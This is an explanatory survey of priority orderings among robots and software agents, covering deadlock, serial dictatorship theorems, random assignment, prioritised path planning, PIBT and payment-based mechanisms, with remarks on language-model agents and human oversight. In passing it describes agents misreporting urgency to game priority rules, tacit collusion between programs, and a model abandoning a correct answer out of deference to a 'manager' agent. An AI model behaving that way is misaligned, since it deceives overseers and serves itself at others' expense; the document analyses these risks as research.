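# Priority orderings among interacting AI agents and what they mean for human control

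## What a priority ordering is and when agents need one

A priority ordering is a ranking that determines which of several agents gets a contested resource first. An *agent* is a robot or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a warehouse robot that plans its own route to a shelf. Operating systems have long ranked the programs that compete for a processor, and traffic law ranks the vehicles that meet at a crossing. More recently, people have begun to run *language-model agents*, which can use tools and choose their actions using a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. A typical one edits code, runs the tests and edits again. Several such agents often share one computer or one paid account, and often nobody has decided which of them goes first. It is an open question whether they will sort themselves into a hierarchy, and what that would mean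 for the people responsible for them.

### What happens without an order

Two robots that enter a warehouse aisle from opposite ends, when it is only wide enough for one, will collide if they cannot sense each other. If they can, both stop and neither gets through. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) uses narrow aisles like this to illustrate *deadlock*, in which agents block one another so that none can proceed. In a related problem, *livelock*, the agents keep moving but make no progress. Müller's example is two storage machines that reach for the same shelf, back off to make room, and then try again at the same moment.

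Ranking the robots would end the standoff, since the lower-ranked one would reverse out. The warehouse could instead make every aisle one-way, put a traffic light at each end, or let the deadlock happen and then back one robot out. One-way aisles need no ranking, but the light and the reversal both require something to decide which robot yields, so each contains a priority rule, even if nobody wrote it down.

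The textbook example of deadlock is Edsger Dijkstra's "dining philosophers" from 1965. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, each waits forever for the other fork. In 1971, Edward Coffman and colleagues listed four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur: only one agent can use a resource at a time, agents keep what they hold while they wait for more, nobody can take it from them, and the agents wait for each other in a circle. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), which turns the problem into a test for language-model agents, describes two classical ways to break the circle. Everyone can pick up forks in one agreed numerical order, or one philosopher can reach in the opposite direction from the rest. Neither method gives any philosopher priority over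 another, but the test itself does, because when two philosophers reach for the same fork at the same instant, the one with the lower number gets it.

With software agents, the usual loss is wasted work. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes starting eleven coding agents at once on a single account with a model provider. Three failed with connection errors, each after consuming about 45,000 tokens (the units of text in which providers meter use), although the service could have handled all eleven one after another. The paper estimates that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented every failure. *ToolSched* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that on a shared computer, an agent inside its own container (a walled-off software environment) by default cannot tell that other agents exist. When its command fails for lack of memory, it may retry repeatedly,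 which deepens the shortage.

*Capacity* is how much of a resource agents can use at once, and *overload* is when demand exceeds it. The aisle has a capacity of one robot, so two robots overload it. Zou and colleagues distinguish memory, where a command that does not fit fails, from processor time, where excess demand only slows every agent down. An ordering can therefore determine which agents get memory, but for processor time it mostly affects how long each one waits. The ordering has no effect when demand is below capacity, and almost any ordering works when the overload is brief, as it was with the eleven coding agents.

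It also matters whose agents they are. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together, from conflict, where agents with different goals reach an outcome that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else. Two robots from one warehouse have a coordination problem, which any clear rule solves. When two delivery robots belong to rival firms, each firm wants its own robot to go first and has a reason to game whatever rule exists.

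### The terms

A *priority rule* is the procedure that produces a priority ordering. For example, the rule "first come, first served" might produce the ordering "A, then C, then B" at nine o'clock this morning. *Multi-Robot Path Deconfliction through Prioritization by Path Prospects* (Wu, Bhattacharya and Prorok, 2019) gives the ordering a mathematical form. Each robot has a score, and comparing scores yields a strict partial order, in which no robot outranks itself, and if A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C. "Partial" means that some pairs may have no ranking, which is harmless if the two robots never meet. Such an order contains no cycles, so if every robot plans its path around the robots above it and ignores those below, no two can each be waiting for the other's plan.

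Orderings can be fixed, dynamic or emergent. A *fixed* ordering is one that somebody sets in advance. *Situation Aware Locomotion for Dual Mobile Cobots in Shared Environments* (2026) gives a very simple example, in which Robot 1 always goes first and Robot 2 stops or drives to a waiting point until the conflict clears. In a *dynamic* ordering, a rule recomputes the order as conditions change. *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (2019) combines the two by having road vehicles start from the ordinary rules of the road and negotiate their order at a junction. An *emergent* ordering arises from the agents' behaviour, without a rule that sets it. For example, if two robots share a doorway and one brakes later than the other, the one that brakes later will get through first every time.

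A *dominance hierarchy* is an emergent ordering in which, for each pair of agents, one regularly insists and the other regularly yields. The idea comes from Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe's observations of hens, published in 1922. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) reports that the modern definition requires repeated contests between the same two animals, a consistent winner, and a loser that gives way by default instead of escalating. For example, a hen may step back from the feeder whenever a particular other hen walks up, before any pecking. Researchers once used access to food as a stand-in for dominance, but this was unreliable because food, mating and aggression often failed to go together. Processor time can be a misleading measure of dominance among AI agents for a similar reason, since the agent that gets the most may merely be the one that asks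 most often.

*Starvation* means an agent waits indefinitely because others are always served first. A long print job starves if short ones keep arriving and the printer always prints the shortest first. The usual remedy is ageing, which raises a job's rank as it waits.

*Priority inheritance* fixes a subtler problem, in which a lower-priority program indirectly delays a higher-priority one. Suppose a low-priority logging program has locked a file that a high-priority control program needs, and a medium-priority program then interrupts the logger. The control program now has to wait for the medium-priority program too, despite outranking it. Under priority inheritance, the logger takes on the control program's rank until it finishes with the file, so the medium-priority program can't hold it up.

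*Deference* occurs when an agent changes its answer or action towards another agent's because of who that agent is. For instance, a program that had a sum right might change it to match the figure from an agent labelled "senior reviewer". Changing an answer because the other agent gave a better argument is not deference. *Collusion* is coordination among agents, whether agreed or tacit, for their own gain at the expense of outsiders or of the system's purpose. Two pricing programs that keep prices high without exchanging a message would be colluding tacitly. *Oversight* is people's ability to see what agents do, understand why, and change or stop it. An operator has oversight of a job queue if they can read it, find out why job 40 is ahead of job 12, and swap them.

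### Where the order comes from

| Source of the order | Example | Who can see it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Robot 1 always precedes Robot 2 | Anyone with access to the list | The designer or operator |
| Arrival time | The first vehicle at the junction crosses first | Anyone who can watch the queue | Agents, by arriving earlier; the operator, by overriding the queue |
| Urgency | The job with the nearest deadline runs first | Whoever holds the deadlines | Whoever states the deadlines, often the agents |
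| Dynamic rule | A job's rank rises as it waits | Whoever runs the rule | The designer, through the formula; agents, through what they feed into it |
| Auction | The highest bidder goes first | The auctioneer, and bidders if it publishes results | Bidders, and whoever sets their budgets |
| Learned policy | A trained controller sends one robot ahead | Nobody directly; observers infer it from behaviour | Developers, by retraining |
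| Contest | The first robot to claim right of way keeps it | The agents involved and anyone watching | The agents |
| Emergence | One agent comes to yield to another out of habit | Someone with records of many encounters | Nobody by decree; people can alter the conditions |

Working systems mix these. The queue that Agyemang and colleagues built sorts jobs by four priority levels, then by expected size with the smallest first, and breaks ties by arrival time. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) describes robot arms that stall around a shared work area. An arm in the middle of gripping or releasing something can go first, followed by one within six centimetres of its target. After that, a weighted lottery decides, using a count of past turns to keep it fair. The winner moves straight toward its goal without avoiding the other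 robots, though it still avoids people.

Dynamic rules assign priority on very different grounds. Wu and colleagues put the robot with the fewest possible routes first, reasoning that the others can more easily go around it. One alternative they review lets a robot raise its own priority when it is blocked. In practice this makes robots compete for priority, because the first to raise its own usually gets its way, and a tiny difference in timing can change the whole outcome.

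Two papers disagree about whether auctions for priority are decentralised. *Decentralized Social Navigation with Non-Cooperative Robots via Bi-Level Optimization* (2023) classes first come, first served as centralised and auctions as decentralised, because each agent expresses its own private priority through its bid. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) classes auctions as not decentralised, because a program has to collect the bids and announce the order. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second is probably more useful for questions of control, because whoever runs that program can read and change the order.

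Operators may be able to see a priority order that is invisible to the agents in it. In Zou and colleagues' scheduler, an agent whose command is waiting in the queue cannot tell the delay from a slow command. Agents can also act daily on an emergent order that no person has as a written list.

### Priority, authority and influence

Priority over a resource is easy to confuse with authority to give instructions or influence over another agent's judgement. An ambulance has priority at a crossing, but its driver cannot tell other motorists where to go. A police officer directing traffic has the authority to do that. If a driver always follows a passenger's advice about the route, the passenger has influence but neither priority nor authority.

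For language models, authority has a fairly precise meaning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, define an instruction's privilege as its level of authority over the model's behaviour, which depends on how far the system's designer trusts the source. When instructions conflict, the one with higher privilege wins. In their scheme, developers set these levels and end users do not. AI companies have published similar schemes. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes a "chain of command" that gives every instruction an authority level, and Anthropic's *claude new constitution* names the company, the businesses that build on its model and the end users as the model's "principals", the parties on whose behalf it acts. The terms can be confusing because researchers also speak of a "priority ordering" over instructions. That ordering ranks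 messages within one agent's input and does not determine which of two agents gets the last free slot on a server.

Researchers who study human groups make a similar distinction between dominance and influence. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* follows the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White in distinguishing dominance, which rests on threat or fear, from prestige, which others freely grant to people with skill or knowledge. *How to Get the Biggest Slice of the Cake* distinguishes power, the ability to grant or withhold what others value, from status, which is a matter of respect.

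Evidence about one of these may not apply to another. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* points out that almost no brain imaging study isolates freely given deference from rank in general, so findings about rank cannot be assumed to hold for prestige. It is at least as tempting to overgeneralize with agents. If a language model drops a correct answer because a "manager" agent disagrees, that is evidence of influence, but whether the model would also let the manager's jobs run first has to be tested separately. The three can still reinforce one another. An agent with authority might order others to release a resource, and an agent that controls a resource might trade access for compliance.

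### Five tests of an ordering

The common measures of efficiency for robots are makespan, the time at which the last robot arrives, and flowtime, the sum of all travel times. Wu and colleagues give an example with one robot that has two possible routes and a larger one that has only one. If the robot with two routes goes first, flowtime is 16.6 and makespan is 8.8. If the larger robot goes first, they fall to 15.4 and 8.6, because the other robot takes its second route instead of making the larger one wait. Trying every order to find the best one soon becomes impractical, since ten robots have 3,628,800 possible orders.

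Fairness asks who waits and for how long. Hasan and BusiReddyGari score it by how evenly the philosophers eat. With *N* philosophers, where *m<sub>i</sub>* is the number of meals philosopher *i* gets, fairness is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} |m_i - m_j|}{2N \sum_i m_i}$$

The score is 1 if five philosophers share ten meals equally and 0.2 if one of them eats all ten. It does not measure timing, so a philosopher who goes hungry for an hour and then eats twice counts the same as one who eats two meals at regular intervals. The longest wait therefore has to be measured separately. Fairness can also conflict with efficiency, since always serving the shortest job first keeps the average wait low but may leave long jobs waiting indefinitely.

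Any rule that relies on what agents report about themselves must also resist misreporting. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* uses an auction that is designed to encourage honest bids. It calls an ordering optimal if each robot does best by bidding its true urgency whatever the others bid, and if the order maximises the sum of each robot's urgency times the value of its place in line. With urgencies of 5 and 2, and places worth 10 and 4, putting the more urgent robot first gives 58 and the reverse gives 40. Zou and colleagues instead check claims against behaviour. Their agents declare how much memory a command will need, and the scheduler multiplies each declaration by the geometric mean of the ratio of actual to declared use over the previous 256 commands. If commands have regularly used half of what agents asked for, the scheduler halves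 the next request. The correction is meant for honest misjudgement. It would also reduce the effect of habitual exaggeration, but an agent that exaggerated only once in a hundred commands would largely escape it.

Robustness concerns what happens when an agent fails or conditions change. If a rule always favours Robot 1 and Robot 1 breaks down in the aisle, Robot 2 waits indefinitely. An auction is vulnerable instead to a failure in the program that collects the bids.

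The last test is whether an operator can find out the current order, learn the reason for it, and change it in time to matter. A fixed list does well on this test, but a learned policy may do well on all the others and still leave the operator unsure what the order is or why.

### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical proofs can show that a rule never produces deadlock, or that no agent waits longer than a certain time, in every case that meets their assumptions, but not that a real warehouse or server meets those assumptions. Trials on robots include the effects of slipping wheels, late messages and braking distances, but usually involve only a handful of machines. Records of automated systems in service cover years of use with real money at stake, but seldom show what would have happened under a different rule in the same circumstances.

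Simulations of learning agents give the clearest evidence about priority orderings that nobody designed, because a researcher can leave out any ranking rule, change one condition at a time and see whether ranks appear. But these agents are simple, and the results may not hold for language models. Experiments with language-model agents test the systems people deploy, though changing the prompt or model version can alter the result. Runs on real machines and accounts add real permissions and files, and the agents can interfere with each other in ways no experimenter planned. There are few such runs so far, and they are hard to repeat.

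## What can be proved about fixed orders

Mathematicians have proved more about fixed priority orderings than about dynamic or emergent ones. Economists study fixed orders to hand out goods without money, and roboticists study them to plan collision-free routes.

### Picking in turn

Suppose four robots share four charging bays and each needs one. Under *serial dictatorship*, the robots choose in a fixed order, and each takes the free bay it ranks highest. No robot can get a bay it prefers by misreporting its ranking. Its report doesn't change its place in the order or which bays earlier robots took, and a truthful report already gets it the bay it most prefers among those left.

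Svensson (1999), in *Strategy-proof allocation of indivisible goods*, proved that a rule is strategy-proof, nonbossy and neutral if and only if it is a serial dictatorship. The theorem covers finite numbers of indivisible goods and individuals, where each individual gets one good, nobody owns the goods beforehand and no money changes hands. *Strategy-proof* means that no agent can do better by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others report. *Nonbossy* means that an agent cannot change what someone else gets without changing what it gets itself. *Neutral* means that the names of the goods don't matter. If every robot swaps bays A and B in its ranking, the robot that would have got A gets B instead, and vice versa.

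*On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency* (Babaioff and Manaker Morag, 2024) shows why all three conditions matter by describing rules that each violate just one. A rule that gives each agent in turn the worst of what remains, according to the agent's own ranking, is nonbossy and neutral, but agents would lie. A rule that always gives Robot 1 bay A and Robot 2 bay B leaves no reason to lie, because it ignores the robots' rankings, but it is not neutral. If Robot 1's ranking decides every robot's bay, nobody gains by lying, but Robot 1 is bossy, because it can change which bays the other robots get by editing the lower part of its ranking and still get its own favourite. Nonbossiness is harder to give up than it may look. An agent that can change what others get without losing anything itself can sell favours, which is a serious flaw if the agents might collude.

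Svensson shows that if the individuals own the goods at the start, a different rule is the only one that is strategy-proof, leaves nobody worse off than before and wastes no opportunity for mutual gain. Under that rule, the individuals trade until no group could do better by trading among themselves.

Similar theorems hold when agents can receive several goods. *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Multiple Assignments* (2001) replaces neutrality with the condition that every allocation must result from some set of reports. This lets the order depend on earlier choices, so Robot 2 might pick next if Robot 1 took bay A, and Robot 3 otherwise. Babaioff and Manaker Morag keep neutrality and prove that the only rules left fix both the order and the number of goods each agent may take. Such rules can be very unfair. Suppose five agents share 1,000 goods and the last to pick might want only five of them.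 To guarantee that agent at least one good it wants, the rule must limit the other four to one good each. The last agent then gets 996 goods, even if all five agents value every good equally.

### Drawing the order at random

A fixed list always favours the same agents, so the usual remedy is to draw the order by lot. This is called *random serial dictatorship*, or random priority, and it makes every order equally likely. No agent gains by lying about its preferences, because reports do not affect the draw. As Aziz (2016) notes in *A Comment on the Averseness of Random Serial Dictatorship to Stochastic Dominance*, the result is also *ex post efficient*, meaning that no reassignment of the goods could make one agent better off without making another worse off. However, some agent still comes last in every draw, and repeating the draw does not limit how many times in a row an agent can lose.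 If four robots draw lots for a single slot every hour, each has about a 6% chance of losing all of any given ten consecutive draws.

In *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001) found a subtler flaw, using an example with four agents and four objects. Suppose the agents are robots and the objects are charging bays. Bays a and b charge quickly, while c and d charge slowly. Bays a and c are on the west side of the building, and b and d are on the east. Every robot ranks the bays by speed first and then by distance. Robots 1 and 2 work in the west, so they rank the bays a, b, c, d. Robots 3 and 4 work in the east, so they rank them b, a, d, c.

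There are 24 possible orders. Robot 1 picks first in six of them and takes a. It picks second in another six. In four of these, an eastern robot has already taken b, so Robot 1 still gets a. In the other two, Robot 2 has taken a, so Robot 1 gets b. Both fast bays are always gone by the third pick, so Robot 1 takes c in the six orders where it picks third. It picks last in the remaining six, getting d in the two where Robot 2 picks just before it and c in the other four. Robot 1 therefore gets a in 10 orders, b in 2, c in 10 and d in 2. By symmetry, every robot has a 5/12 chance of its first choice, 1/12 of its second, 5/12 of its third and 1/12 of its last.

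Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, in *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments*, describe a lottery that all four agents prefer and that needs only a coin toss. On heads, Robots 1 and 3 get the fast bays on their own sides, and Robots 2 and 4 get the slow ones. On tails, Robots 2 and 4 get the fast bays on their own sides, and Robots 1 and 3 get the slow ones.

| Chance of getting | Random order | Coin toss |
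|---|---|---|
| First choice | 5/12 | 6/12 |
| First or second choice | 6/12 | 6/12 |
| One of the top three choices | 11/12 | 12/12 |

The coin toss is never worse and sometimes better, so every robot prefers it, however much weight the robot gives to speed or distance. Bogomolnaia and Moulin call a lottery *ordinally efficient* if no other lottery beats it in this way for everyone.

The loss comes from draws in which two robots from the same side pick first. If Robots 1 and 2 pick first, one of them ends up in b, which both eastern robots want more. No later swap can fix this, because the robot in b would only give it up for a, and its neighbour already has a. Before the draw, however, each western robot has a 1/12 chance of b and each eastern robot has a 1/12 chance of a. Both sides would gain by trading those chances, and also by trading their chances of c and d.

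This problem cannot arise with three agents or fewer. Manea (2009) proved that in larger groups, random order is inefficient whenever any ex post efficient lottery is. If agents may refuse objects, random order can also waste them. An object may go unclaimed in one draw, while an agent that would have accepted it gets nothing in another. *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* (2026) shows that with three objects, this waste never exceeds one-sixth for any agent and object.

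Bogomolnaia and Moulin's alternative, *probabilistic serial*, treats each object as a supply of probability. All agents draw on their favourite object at the same speed, and move to their next choice when it runs out. Here, Robots 1 and 2 would use up bay *a* and Robots 3 and 4 would use up bay *b*. Each pair would then share its slow bay, which gives the same odds as the coin toss. But Aziz points out that probabilistic serial is not strategy-proof, so if agents might lie, a designer may reasonably prefer the random order and accept the loss.

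### Planning routes in order

Michael Erdmann and Tomás Lozano-Pérez proposed *prioritised planning* in 1987. It is essentially serial dictatorship applied to routes. The highest-ranked robot plans its quickest route, ignoring the others. Each later robot plans the quickest route that avoids all higher-ranked robots at every moment. Because each robot plans only once, this is faster than joint planning, where the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of robots. This speed is why *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) still builds on the method and trains a model to choose the order.

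The last robot to pick will always have a bay available, but may have no way to reach it. In *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Ma, Harabor and colleagues (2018) worked out how badly route planning can fail in this way. In their model, a robot moves to a neighbouring place or waits at each step, and two robots cannot occupy the same place or swap places directly. A plan is *consistent* with an order if removing a lower-ranked robot would never let a higher-ranked one arrive sooner.

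Some solvable problems provably have no workable fixed order. In one example, two robots share a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5, that is too narrow for them to pass each other. A recess off square 3 has room for one robot. Robot A has to get from square 1 to square 5, and Robot B from 5 to 1.

If A plans first, it drives straight through and reaches square 3 at step 2. B cannot get into the recess before step 3, so A is already in the way and B has no route. The layout is symmetrical, so ranking B first fails too. But the robots can change places if B waits for one step and A drives to square 3 and then into the recess. B then drives past and arrives at step 5, and A comes back out and arrives at step 6. This requires B to wait for A at the start and A to wait for B later. Morag, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Prioritised Planning* that robots sometimes need to exchange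 priorities as they go.

A small change gives a problem that only one order can solve. Suppose B now starts at square 3 and must reach square 2, while A must still get from 1 to 5. If A ranks first, B moves into the recess, waits there while A passes, and reaches square 2 at step 4. If B ranks first, it moves to square 2 at once and stays there, so A can never get past.

Even when several fixed orders work, the best of them may not produce an optimal plan. Ma and colleagues describe a layout where the shortest total travel time is 48 steps, but the best any fixed order can achieve is 49. The optimal plan sends one robot ahead of another at an early crossing and behind it at a later one. In a similar layout, the last robot could arrive at step 7, but under any fixed order it arrives at step 8 or later. These examples show only that a loss is possible, and in the same paper's experiments, searching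 over orders usually gave nearly optimal plans.

Finally, the right order can fail if a robot chooses the wrong route among several equally short ones. Morag and colleagues give an example with three robots, in which the second must choose among several five-step detours that are equally good for it. One gives a total travel time of 13. Another makes the third robot wait a step, for a total of 14. Yet another passes through the third robot's starting place, and the plan fails because that robot cannot get out of the way.

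When prioritised planning fails, the operator cannot tell whether the cause is the order, the tie-breaking or the problem itself. Trying every combination of order and routes is rarely practical. Morag and colleagues prove that, where some passages are one-way, deciding whether any combination will work is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Ma and colleagues' search starts with no ranking and ranks two robots only when their routes collide, backtracking if it gets stuck. It solved problems with 600 robots in less than a minute, on layouts where robots can always wait out of the way. It can still miss a solution, because it does not try every tied route. Morag and colleagues' algorithm tries them all and, given enough time, is certain to find the best prioritised plan if one exists.

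### Layouts where any order works

*Prioritized Planning Algorithms for Trajectory Coordination of Multiple Mobile Robots* (Čáp, Novák and colleagues, 2014) traces these failures to two kinds of conflict. A higher-ranked robot may park on the only route to another robot's destination, or it may run over a lower-ranked robot that has nowhere to go. Both can be prevented if every robot has a route that avoids the starting places of lower-ranked robots and the destinations of higher-ranked ones.

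The proof takes the robots in priority order. The first robot follows its route, which avoids everyone else's starting place. The second robot waits at its starting place until the first has arrived. Nothing can hit it there, and the first robot's destination is not on its route, so it can then drive to its destination. The third robot waits for both, and so on. Moving one robot at a time would be very slow, but it guarantees that a plan exists. The planner can then look for quicker routes that let robots move at the same time.

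In a *well-formed* layout, every robot has a route that avoids all the other robots' starting places and destinations, so the argument works for any order. Ma and colleagues state the guarantee in this general form. It does not hold for the original version of prioritised planning, because a high-ranked robot may take a shortcut through another robot's starting place. Čáp and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm to keep robots out of each other's starting places. Morag and colleagues do the same for destinations, and note that the restriction can make routes longer.

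Designers of shared spaces should put parking, charging and loading spots away from the through routes. In a warehouse, this applies to every stopping place, because each job starts where the last one ended. Dead ends are particularly bad places to stop. Ryan (2011), in *Exploiting Subgraph Structure in Multi-Robot Path Planning*, points out that in a dead-end corridor too narrow for passing, the last robot in must be the first out, so the robots cannot follow an order that ranks the innermost one first. In a well-formed layout, an operator can choose the order for speed or fairness, and change it before the next round of planning, without creating a deadlock.

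This works because a robot waiting in its own bay holds nothing that the others need, so one of Coffman's four conditions for deadlock is not met. Software designers can get a similar effect by making jobs queue before they take any memory, although a job that needs more memory halfway through can still cause deadlock.

### Paying for priority

So far, we have assumed that the planner knows how urgent each journey is. If the robots belong to different firms, each firm has a reason to exaggerate how urgent its journeys are. *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses payments to remove that reason. Svensson's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that no money changes hands.

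Each agent reports how much it values arriving and what each step of travel costs it. Its welfare is the value of arriving minus the cost of the journey. Before looking at any reports, the planner draws a set of random orders, 100 in most of the experiments, and works out the routes for each. It then chooses the plan with the highest total reported welfare, and charges each agent for the harm its preferences do to the others. If *S* is the set of plans, *d\** is the chosen plan and *w<sub>j</sub>*(*d*) is agent *j*'s reported welfare under plan *d*, agent *i* pays

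$$p_i = \max_{d \in S} \sum_{j \neq i} w_j(d) - \sum_{j \neq i} w_j(d^*)$$

For example, suppose arriving is worth 30 to each of two drones, A and B. Whichever goes first takes 4 steps and the other takes 6. Each step costs A 3 and B 1. With A first, A's welfare is 18 and B's is 24, for a total of 42. With B first, A's welfare is 12 and B's is 26, for a total of 38. The planner puts A first because that total is higher, and charges A 2, the amount B loses by going second. B pays nothing. If B had claimed that each step cost it 5, the planner would have put B first and charged it 6, the amount A loses by going second. B would then have been left with 26 − 6 = 20, which is less than the 24 it gets by reporting its true cost.

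The set of plans must not depend on the costs the agents report. Many fast planning algorithms use these reported costs to decide where to search, so an agent could lie to steer the search towards plans it likes, and the payments would no longer make honesty its best strategy. Drawing the priority orders before the agents report prevents this, but the set may not include the best plan. Friedrich and colleagues also tested a version that finds the best possible plan, but it could not solve their larger problems in the time allowed.

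The researchers' baseline was a single random order with no payments, which is also strategy-proof. They call it first come, first served, and note that the European Union's rules for drone airspace take this approach. Sampling 100 orders produced higher welfare than the baseline, and in a test with 1,810 agents, most payments were zero or very small. The size of the welfare gain depends heavily on how much the agents' costs and values differ, which the researchers chose themselves. The case for payments is therefore strongest when some journeys are much more urgent than others.

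The method also requires agents that can pay, and maximising total welfare can leave some of them badly off. The guarantee assumes that agents do not lie about their starting points or destinations, and it covers other lies only when a single agent lies alone. The planner must also be able to find a plan for every order it draws. Friedrich and colleagues ensure this by letting agents wait in private garages and disappear on arrival, which makes the layout well-formed. Drones might come close to this if they wait on their own pads and land out of the way, but a robot that stops in a warehouse aisle does not.

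### Rule-breakers and orders nobody chose

Strategy-proofness is about what agents report, and an agent can report honestly and then move out of turn. In the corridor problem that only one order can solve, A ranks first and B is supposed to move into the recess. If B goes straight to square 2 and A brakes to avoid a crash, B arrives at step 1 instead of step 4 and A is stuck, despite its higher rank. The outcome depends on which robot is more willing to risk a collision, as in the game of Chicken. Čáp and colleagues' guarantee excludes such cases by assuming that robots follow their plans to within a set tolerance and that every message eventually arrives. Someone has to enforce the order, and the proofs do not cover how to do so.

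The theorems also assume that somebody has chosen a rule. Svensson's result limits the rules a designer can adopt, but gives no reason to expect agents to form a hierarchy on their own. Ma and colleagues' definition of consistency could still help an observer recognise a hierarchy. If B often waits for A, and A never arrives later because of B, the robots are behaving as though A ranks first, even if nobody decided that it should. The observer would need trials and records to find out how the pattern arose and whether it would last if A's brakes or B's software changed.

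## Priority rules tested on robots

No fixed priority order works in every layout, so programs that plan for robot fleets often build the order during planning or change it while the robots move. Researchers have tested such rules mostly in simulation, where they can add robots without buying them, and only occasionally on physical machines.

### Ranking robots only when their routes collide

*Priority-based search*, introduced by Ma and colleagues in 2018, ranks two robots only when their routes collide. Every robot first plans its quickest route as if it were alone. The program then finds a collision between two robots and considers ranking either one above the other, with the lower-ranked robot replanning its route. Any robot already ranked below the one that replans may have to replan as well. The program pursues the ranking with the shorter total travel time and repeats the process until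 no collisions remain. If some robot has no route, the program goes back and tries the other ranking.

Most pairs of robots never meet, so the program never has to rank them. The largest test had 600 robots, which make 179,700 pairs, on a map from a video game. The search looked at an average of only 183 partial orders before it found one that worked, and each of these added one pair to an earlier one. Robots in this test disappeared from the map on arrival, so none could block another by stopping at its destination.

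Ma and colleagues also compared the search with orders fixed in advance, on a 20-by-20 grid that was either empty or had a tenth of its squares blocked. They tried the order in which the problem listed the robots, longest trip first, shortest trip first, and the best of ten random orders. The search and the ten random orders solved everything except some problems with more than 70 robots on the partly blocked grid. The other three orders often failed. Putting the shortest trips first failed most often, because robots with short trips arrive early and then block the rest.

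On problems that an optimal method could also solve, the search's total travel time was never more than 4% above the optimum. The listed order was more than 5% above it, and often much more. Shortest trip first failed most often, but on the problems it did solve, its travel time was very close to the search's. The random orders had ten times as much computing time as the search, but their high success rate still suggests that a planner gains a lot just by trying more than one order.

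### Pushing robots out of the way

Priority-based search plans whole trips before any robot moves. In 2019, Keisuke Okumura and colleagues introduced *priority inheritance with backtracking* (PIBT), which instead plans only each robot's next step, then repeats the process.

Suppose robots A, B and C stand in a row on squares 1, 2 and 3. They all need to move right, and square 4 is free. A has the highest priority, so it chooses first and picks square 2. B is in the way, so it temporarily inherits A's priority and has to find somewhere to go before any other robot chooses. B picks square 3, so C inherits the same priority and picks square 4. C can move there, so all three robots move one square right in the same step.

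Now suppose a wall replaces square 4 and there is a free alcove beside square 2. C inherits A's priority as before, but it cannot stay, because B has requested C's square, and it cannot go left, because two robots cannot swap places. C's attempt fails, so B backtracks and tries its next choice, the alcove. B moves there, A moves to square 2, and C stays where it is. Without the alcove, B's attempt would fail too, and A would have to wait despite its rank. The method is named after priority inheritance in processors, which helps a task finish its work, but here a robot inherits a higher rank so that it can get out of the way.

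PIBT prevents starvation with a form of ageing. In a common version, each robot starts with a different fraction between 0 and 1, gains 1 for every step it spends away from its goal, and drops back to its starting fraction when it arrives. A robot that has been travelling for 40 steps has a priority of at least 40, and one that set off ten steps ago has less than 11, so the newcomer cannot outrank the older robot before it arrives. The robot with the highest priority gets closer to its goal with every step. It soon arrives and drops down the order, and another robot takes its place, so every robot either arrives while others are ahead of it or eventually reaches the top itself.

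*winPIBT* (Okumura, Tamura and Défago, 2019) states that every robot is guaranteed to reach its goal within *D* × *N* steps, where *D* is the greatest distance between any two places on the map and *N* is the number of robots. On an empty grid of 20 by 20 squares, *D* is 38, so with 50 robots the limit is 1,900 steps. Most robots would arrive far sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee that the slowest one will arrive any earlier than that.

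The guarantee requires every pair of neighbouring places to lie on a loop of at least three places. The top robot can then always push the robot in front of it around the loop. Even if the loop is full, every robot on it can move forward one place, with the last taking the place the top robot just left. An open floor meets this condition, but a floor with a dead end does not. *Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (Zhou, Zhao and Ren, 2024) describes the condition more loosely, as every place lying on some loop, which isn't quite enough. If a single narrow passage joins two loops and one of them is full, a robot trying to enter the full loop could wait forever, whatever its priority.

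Even on a suitable map, the theorem guarantees only that each robot will reach its goal at some point, not that all the robots will be at their goals at the same time. A robot that has arrived drops in the priority order, and another may push it off its goal. This matters little in a warehouse where each robot gets a new job when it arrives, but a fleet that has to park at the end of the day might never finish parking.

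### Robots that have to turn

PIBT assumes that if a robot agrees to leave a square, the square will be free one step later. Many warehouse robots can only drive forwards, so they may have to turn first. If C has to turn before leaving its square, B will drive into C.

One solution is to plan slightly further ahead. In *Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations*, Yukhnevich and Andreychuk (2025) let each robot choose a short sequence of moves, turns and waits. With a single action, a robot can only stay put or enter the square in front of it, but with five it can reach any of 35 squares. During a longer sequence, a robot might run into two others at different moments, and both would inherit the same priority, so the planner rejects any sequence that would cause this. It also lets robots change their choices within a step if another robot then cannot find a way through.

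The planner in *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (Tao, Yu and Hu, 2026) still plans one step at a time, but it separates the square a robot requests from the action the robot takes next. In the paper's example with three robots, the first requests the second's square, the second requests the third's, and the third requests an empty one. The second and third robots face the wrong way, so they turn while the first waits. All three then move together in the next step. If robots form a full circle, with each requesting the next one's square, the planner holds them all in place until every one faces the right way.

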